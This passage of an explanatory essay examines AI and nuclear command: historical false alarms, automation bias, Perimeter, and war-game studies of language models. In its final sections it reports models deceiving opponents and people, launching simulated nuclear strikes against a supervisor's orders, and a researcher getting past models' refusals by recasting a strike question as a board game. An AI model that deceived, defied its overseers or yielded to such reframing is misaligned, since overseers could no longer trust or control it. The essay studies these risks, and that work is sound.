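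Johnson complained instead that dramatic stories distract people from duller failures. The answers Brewer and his colleagues collected in 2020 are consistent with this. The danger people mentioned most often was that AI would end the world or take it over, which 56 people named. Surveillance and job losses came next. Ordinary mistakes were not among the five most common kinds of answer. But respondents were asked for the first thing that came to mind, which favours vivid ideas, and they were thinking about AI in general. When Carpenter asked specifically about weapons, people did raise mistakes and civilian deaths.

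Films also differ in the failures they show. *The Terminator* encourages people to ask whether a machine might turn against its makers, which is a poor guide to how the software in a warning centre might fail. In *WarGames*, officers see a simulated Soviet attack on their screens and have to decide whether it is real. The training tape of 1979 caused much the same confusion four years before the film.

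## Whether a human check makes narrow systems safe enough

The simulated attack in *WarGames* raises the question of whether a simple warning program can be dangerous while a person still makes the decisions. The officer who checks the program has to recognise a mistake to stop it, often within minutes and sometimes with no information except what the same computer supplies. This makes the check less reliable than the misconception argument implies. According to that argument, the program can't be very dangerous because it has no aims of its own and will not try to get round the officer, so the officer should catch its mistakes.

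### How often an alarm would be real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good sensor would be false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack. Over 100 million periods, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give almost 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

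The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack, d is the chance that the sensor detects one, and f is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. Better software could cut f to a tenth of its value, but an alarm would still be real only about 9% of the time. Requiring two independent sensors to agree helps much more. They would give a false alarm together only once in a million periods, and a joint alarm would be real about 91% of the time, but the pair would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

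The false alarm rates can be multiplied this way only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens when some false alarms affect both sensors.

| Arrangement | Chance of an alarm in an attack | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | About 9% |
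| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 91% |
| Two sensors that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 98% | 1 in 100,000 | About 50% |
| Two sensors that share half of their false alarms | 98% | 1 in 2,000 | About 2% |

If one AI model processes the data from both an infrared satellite and a radar, the two sensors can stop being independent checks on each other, much as using one model for several jobs in a headquarters weakens separate checks. Sunlight on a cloud may fool the satellite but not the radar, whereas a mistaken assumption from the model's training could make it misread the data from both. The model might still be more accurate on average than either sensor, because it can combine clues too weak for either to report, but officers would need the sensors' own readings to check it.

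The formula applies to the officer too. Suppose an officer with separate evidence passes on 90% of real alarms from the single sensor and only 1% of false ones. About 47% of the alarms that reached the next level of command would then be real. An officer who can see only the computer's conclusion might pass on nearly every alarm, and the share that were real would stay close to 1%.

The chance of an attack also changes with events. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about half the time. Officers therefore have good reason to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, when a false alarm would also do the most harm.

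### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States has long relied on two kinds of sensor. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars then track the missile. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and adjustments, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms escalated to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people. None reached the last stage, which would have included the president.

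Only one of those four alarms involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had launched for training. In another, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object falling from space for a submarine-launched missile, as the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes. The other two came from faults in the warning computers and their communications.

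On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, as did those at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers recognised the alarm as false because other warning systems showed no launches.

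Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive considers this a distortion. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force's chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

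In a well-known story about this alarm, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that it was false. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, which became public in 2020, raise doubts about the story, and Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

The next year's alarms had a simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check its communication lines. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random.

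At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines, while his colleagues called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts identified the warning as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern the officers would expect in an attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

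Officers could make this comparison because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data without going through NORAD. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

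Investigators judged the danger of these events differently. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine and many more orders would have had to follow. In 1985 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements fit the facts, because GAO was assessing the early steps that forces took, while the senators were assessing how close the country came to an actual launch.

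Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear accidents, is less reassured by how the alarms ended. He argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if political tensions had been serious. The calculation about a crisis supports his argument, since the same false signal would have seemed much more likely to be real during one. Marshall Shulman, the State Department adviser who had criticised Carter's nuclear directive, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

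The alarms could also have affected Soviet behaviour. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, privately told Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own, leading to a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

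NORAD's repairs included more automation. To guard against a fault that engineers now understood, new software checked that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and an alarm would sound if a message reported an attack. NORAD's officers also got a display of the messages they were sending, which they could not see before. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This rule gave officers a better chance of catching a fault that nobody had foreseen.

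The whole repair cost over $16 million, according to GAO. Replacing the chip alone would not have been enough. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO report, attributed the system's wider problems to poor management and inadequate computers.

### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) retells how Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a computer error and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. In later interviews, Petrov said the system had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real attack to be much larger. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

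Much of the public account comes from Petrov's recollections, so its details are less certain than those of the 1980 alarms, on which American investigators published technical findings. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think the Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation, but other officers and the leaders might have doubted the warning too.

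Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can use information that the sensors don't provide. But he was guessing how a war would begin, and he would have been wrong if the United States had started with a small attack. A programmer could have written the same guess into the software. The stronger reason to have a person there is that Petrov could question the whole situation without needing a list of possible errors written in advance.

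None of the three failures came from machine learning, so a ban on modern AI would not have prevented them. They suggest that a machine can be dangerous without being general or self-directed, since the failure of a 46-cent chip led bomber crews to start their engines. They also support human control, since people caught every error.

But this record cannot show that people are reliable enough. American officers correctly dismissed 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980. If they had a 2% chance of wrongly confirming an attack each time, they would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all 147 cases without a mistake. Even this long run of successes therefore does not quite rule out a 2% failure rate, which would be intolerable in a nuclear force. The officers also worked in peacetime, when they had good reason to doubt that war had begun.

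### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias could weaken the human check without any change in the rules. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, then told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none. So an officer's promise to check a warning carefully is a poor guide to what the officer will do.

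*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries practised identifying pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy, then each judged ten, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser, at random, as either extensively tested or still in testing.

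People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces too much confidence in AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on AI but not how often they relied on it too much.

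Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Warning officers rarely get to practise on real attacks, so nobody can be sure how confident they should be.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only rounds in which the pictures contained enough information to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated error rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for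 the public.

This is encouraging evidence about military training, though it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets also got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, hardly more than they would have got by guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found that cadets made fewer errors. But the cadets were students identifying aircraft without real consequences, not experienced officers deciding whether a nuclear attack had begun.

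Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates distrust. Their total of 1,592 rounds for the public is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the person had no reason to change their first answer because the advice agreed with it.

Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests were good, but nobody can test warning software in a real nuclear attack.

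Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose new software cuts false alarms by 90%, but officers grow so used to correct warnings that they fail to catch ten times as large a share of the false alarms that remain. As many false alarms would then reach the country's leaders as before.

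### The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases

The Patriot air-defence system shows how a narrow program and its operators can fail together in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. The system's software tracks objects in the air and helps tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid. The crews' established practice of using the automated settings by default made the failures worse.

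Kahn and colleagues distinguish a person's bias from an organisation's rules. If commanders tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, an operator may cause an accident by following orders. Training individuals to be sceptical would not solve that problem. A human in the loop at a nuclear warning centre would need both the ability and the permission to doubt the machine.

People can also cause a disaster by misreading or rejecting correct information. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either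 account, the information from Aegis was better than the information the crew acted on.

### How AI could support the human check

The *Vincennes* case is a reason to want better machines as well as better-trained people. Schwartz and Horowitz write that supporters of AI in nuclear command hope it will make early warning more accurate, and argue that it could also search a country's own command system for weaknesses. They add that AI would improve early warning less against a country with few missiles, since there would be less data to process.

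During the June 1980 alarm, officers needed several minutes to discover that their displays disagreed and that the sensors had detected nothing. A program could compare all the displays with the sensor data in less than a second. The time saved would serve Mineiro's aim of giving a president longer to decide. In 1979 a president had only three to seven minutes, according to Robert Gates, a former defence secretary.

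One cautious design would let AI question an alarm but never raise or cancel one. If such a program flagged 90% of false alarms as suspicious and only 1% of real ones, an unflagged alarm from the single sensor would be real about 9% of the time, up from 1%. A general could then give more attention to the unflagged alarms. But officers might dismiss a real attack that the program had flagged, and an enemy would have a reason to tamper with the program. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar concern when they asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

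Evaluators could use simulated alarms to test crews and software together, and regular practice with them could also keep officers from trusting accurate software too much. The simulations would have to run on separate equipment, since simulated attack data on the live system caused the 1979 alarm. NORAD later built a test centre outside its Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for this reason.

### Perimeter and the Soviet "dead hand"

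All of these safeguards depend on governments keeping a person in the process. The Soviet Union moved towards removing that person with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American surprise attack would kill them and cut their communications before they could order retaliation.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Perimeter reportedly worked. Once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, these officers could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

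Perimeter therefore kept a human decision but moved it to a few people who would have had little information and strong reasons to believe that their country was being destroyed. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would control launch orders and that so much of the process was automated. The National Security Archive says the system may have operated until at least the early 1990s, while Schwartz and Horowitz think some form of it may still be active. Russia has released too little information for outsiders to be sure.

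Perimeter had an important advantage over an automatic response to early warning, because it reportedly waited for nuclear explosions. An earthquake would shake the ground without producing radiation, so the separate sensors offered some protection against a false alarm. Leaders who trusted Perimeter might also have felt less pressure to launch at the first warning, since they could expect retaliation even if they died. But the system could still have misread a nuclear accident or a single explosion that coincided with a communications failure.

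### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own. They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones would leave a president too little time to respond. They hoped that an automated system that could carry out a response leaders had chosen in advance would convince an enemy that a surprise attack could not succeed.

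This proposal would make the false-alarm problem much worse. If warheads might destroy the command system before the president can act, the machine has to act before they land, so it would have to rely on warning sensors, whereas Perimeter could wait for explosions. In the single-sensor example, 99% of its launches would be mistakes. Two independent sensors would reduce this to about 9%, which is still far too high for an irreversible decision.

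Michael Horowitz also objected to an AI-based command system because of automation bias, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Lowther and McGiffin might add a human veto, but people might not use it in time. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger with the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear strike.

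The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet Union thought it did, because American submarines could retaliate after an attack on Washington. ChinaTalk's discussion of nuclear AI includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not. The need depends on how much a government fears losing its leaders and forces, so American restraint is weak evidence of what a more vulnerable state would do.

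### Automatic threats in a crisis with Russia

A government might also automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable, since a machine would not back down as a leader might. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

They tested the idea in the experiment on British politicians and citizens from the previous section. In its scenario, set in 2030, President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or aircraft. People control the launch in one version, while in the other Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm both threats.

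In the first public sample, of 800 people, those who read about the automatic threat thought Russian nuclear use after a NATO attack was about 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about the ordinary threat did. They also thought an accidental Russian launch was about 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed a NATO attack, compared with 10.9% of the ordinary-threat group. In the second sample, of about 1,060 people, the automatic threat was milder and did not say a computer would make the final decision. Those who read it still found it more credible than the ordinary threat, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to back down.

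The 117 members of parliament responded differently. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% for both threats, and did not see accidents as significantly more likely with the automatic one. But their support for a NATO attack was about nine points lower when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain how a machine would behave, or may have thought that an automatic system would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

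These results show a possible reason to automate, but not that a government would do it. In a real crisis, an opponent might doubt that the system was switched on, whereas the participants had confirmation from intelligence agencies. Each politician also read both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them. The study measured only how the target of a threat might react. A leader who made the threat would have to accept the risk of a false alarm in a system designed to proceed even if the leader had second thoughts.

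Singer's claim that leaders would never give up the decision is probably right for most leaders in peacetime, but war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University, suggest that it may be less reliable in a crisis. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared a complete breakdown of command often wanted to automate their nuclear launch capability. The players did not have to explain how to build such a system and gave up no real control, but the same fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

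## How general-purpose models behave in simulated nuclear crises and as agents

In Jacquelyn Schneider's war games, human players decided how much to hand over to a machine. She also worked on an early study in which language models were the players, and other researchers have since run crisis games with newer models. These games test whether a model with nothing at stake in a conflict might still push a leader towards nuclear war. They are less useful for judging Puwal's 2024 claim that existing AI does not think independently and so has no objectives of its own. Agents that AI companies tested in 2026 provide better evidence on that claim.

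### Eight invented countries and the models of 2023

In the early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals. A single language model made the decisions for all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, it could choose up to three actions per country from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. Another model then summarised the consequences, and the summary was added to the next day's prompt. The researchers told the model in its instructions that its actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

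The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination, 150 in all, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. No model became significantly less aggressive during the games. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, which was roughly one nuclear action per game because the eight countries took hundreds of actions in each game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions and ended its explanation for one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

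These models are now obsolete, and GPT-3.5's results were a poor guide even to those of its successor, GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was among the most aggressive of the five models, while GPT-4 was among the least. Rivera and colleagues also warned that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

Their games had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a war game about a US-China crisis to compare language models with national-security experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the game had no nuclear options, and that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adds that the models could not take proper account of differences between opponents.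 The comparison gives reason to doubt that a model would advise as an expert would, but it cannot show whether models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons.

### From prompt to move in one game

Payne, of King's College London, ran a nuclear version with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a larger army.

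In the scenario for one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, each model was told that its opponent was trying to overthrow its government, that defeat would mean prison or execution for its leaders, and that the game would last 20 turns. The models were also told that the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason" but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. At each turn, the software also sent them the military balance and a record of recent moves.

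A model then wrote its answer in three stages. It assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been. It predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides chose at the same time, without seeing each other's current choice.

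The software compared the two actions and gave territory to the side that had taken the more forceful one. It also reduced both sides' forces to reflect their losses. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to simulate an accident. A side that gained enough territory won outright.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional offensive. On turn 19, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised this choice by three steps to all-out nuclear war. Payne records all-out war as the model's own choice in some footnotes, but repeatedly attributes it to the accident in his main text.

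### Nuclear use in 95% of games

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games but never chose all-out war. No model selected any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

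GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won three-quarters of the games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another.

The 95% figure received wide press coverage. In AI Frontiers, Singer quotes a New York Post headline that described the models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and calls the headline accurate. But Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support this comparison. Payne compares the models with real leaders since 1945, who knew that a nuclear strike would kill people. A better comparison would be with people playing the same game.

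### What the rules and scenarios encouraged

Those rules rewarded force. The more forceful side gained ground, and the scoring counted troops and weapons lost in a nuclear strike but not destroyed cities. All-out war ended the game in disaster for both sides only if both chose it on the same turn. The models did not see the numerical value of each action, but they saw the results of earlier turns. A concession could only lose territory, so the complete absence of concessions may be due as much to the game as to the models.

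The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Gemini chose all-out war after being told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that follows its instructions closely would do much the same. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines had different plots from the open-ended games. They involved an expected nuclear attack, the overthrow of a government, a winner-takes-all contest for minerals and a military standoff. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

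Another objection is that the models may have been continuing a familiar story. Their training data included Cold War strategy and probably many thrillers. Payne's character sheets describe a young, charismatic president facing an erratic party leader, which strongly suggests Kennedy and Khrushchev. The party leader's sheet says he is known for unpredictable behaviour, so it is unsurprising that a model playing him described unpredictability as a useful tool.

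Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style in both roles. The same story also led to very different games. In one scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to nuclear threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This is good evidence that the story did not determine the outcome, but the models may still have been playing a part rather than reasoning about a war, since two actors can play the same part differently.

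For a government that wants an adviser, the distinction may matter less than it seems, because a real crisis would also resemble stories in the training data, and a model might continue those stories when an officer asked for advice. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars have written more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models may have learned this bias. They did not test this idea.

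### The same model in three studies

Two studies from August 2026 used simpler questions and got very different answers. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, which developed the military model Defense Llama, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five courses of action to a named nuclear power: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked each of eight models every version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

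Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that models that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make them seem normal.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a board game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Nine rounds had taken place, and the model chose the last move. Its instructions said that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the choice as a game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. Changing the setting was enough to get an answer, which is a reason not to rely on refusals.

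GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much the question matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader of a nuclear power that must prevail within 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Payne, without a deadline | Leader of a nuclear power with up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
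| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a named country, with one question and five options | Less than 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting whole games in one study and single answers in another. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players chose an action on each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of such games would include it, so a low rate per answer can become a high rate per game. The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and lists of options, so no single percentage can describe how likely a model is to use nuclear weapons.

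### Small changes to prompts and settings

If instructions can push a model towards war, they may also restrain it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran ten games for each version, changing either the prompt or the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.

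| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear actions in its ten games, while the version told to think about de-escalation produced none. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, so asking it to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it general knowledge of the subject.

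Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can easily control escalation. Their results undermine any claim that models must always escalate. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Asking a model to write about de-escalation before it acts also comes close to telling it to de-escalate, and an officer who wanted a forceful plan could just as easily ask it to write about escalation.

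Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but those answers can still be wrong. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Some changes that strongly affect a model's behaviour do not look like safety settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's board game, it launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling the model to do all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. When Touchent kept the English prompt but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the difference between 93% and 37% is too large to be chance.

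Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that models reasoning in Japanese draw on these associations. He could not inspect the training data, so this is a guess. The effect was also not general, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

Jensen and colleagues found that the choice of country mattered more than extra warnings of danger. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share for only three of the eight models, by about four to eight percentage points. Differences between countries are not necessarily bias, since some nuclear powers do threaten to use their weapons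 early. But in an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so such patterns may not hold for other questions and models.

### Advice to officers and planners

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Singer objects that leaders would not defer to one anyway. This is a strong objection to treating the games as forecasts of an AI starting a war, but it is less complete once a war has begun. On ChinaTalk, McGuire said that once nuclear weapons were flying, AI would probably make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. Vaddi imagined a president approving a whole plan and autonomous weapons already in the region then striking without separate approval for each strike. He said that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now and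 that he was thinking decades ahead.

The nearer prospect is that military staff will ask models for advice. Elbaum and Panter describe a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that such advice could be inconsistent. When they put the same escalation question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of questions, and for 24% the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

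Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of receiving that advice, and the single answer won't show that the model usually recommends something else. If five offices each ask once, the chance that at least one receives it is about 67%. An office that does might argue for a threat in a meeting, believing that the recommendation came from a careful comparison of the alternatives. Asking many times and reporting all the answers would reveal the disagreement, but not which answer was right.

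The experiments also provide limited evidence about how models would perform as advisers. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of options, whereas a human adviser could suggest talks with conditions attached or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, where they proposed cooperation with conditions. No expert answered the same questions, and nobody measured whether the advice changed a person's decision. Automation bias suggests that the advice would have some influence, but an officer might not accept a recommendation to make a nuclear threat as readily as a suggestion about an aircraft.

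These studies also test only decisions about what a country should do, which are just part of a planner's work. Vaddi's examples include working out which targets other weapons have already destroyed, a factual question that people can sometimes check and that none of these studies tests. The evidence therefore supports keeping models from recommending how far to escalate more strongly than it supports keeping them from sorting reports.

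### Awareness, goals and unrequested steps

Puwal conflates three questions in claiming that existing AI lacks objectives of its own: whether a system is self-aware, whether it has goals, and whether it takes steps nobody requested. A self-aware system would have experiences or understand itself as a being. People can give a system a goal through training or in a prompt. An unrequested step is something a system does towards a goal without being asked, and perhaps despite being forbidden. A system could take such steps without being self-aware.

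Payne uses "self-awareness" to mean the models' assessments of their own skill at tasks such as forecasting, which his software required them to write on every turn. The results show that a model can sensibly describe its own weaknesses, but this is not evidence that it experiences anything.

Claude's deception in the same games is a better example of a model doing something nobody requested. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, its actions were more forceful than its announcements in 60% to 70% of cases. The game allowed bluffing and the scenario gave Claude the aim of prevailing, but nobody told it to mislead its opponent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a more serious case, in which some of the 12 models in simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) deceived people without instruction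 or launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Training can also give a model tendencies that its user did not ask for. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint as it lost. Payne suspects that this came from training in which people rewarded cautious answers, though he cannot check this from outside the company. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to win but declined to launch in 57% of Japanese runs in which launching was the only way to do so. Both tendencies favoured peace, but in each case the model failed to pursue its user's goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only does what people tell it to do.

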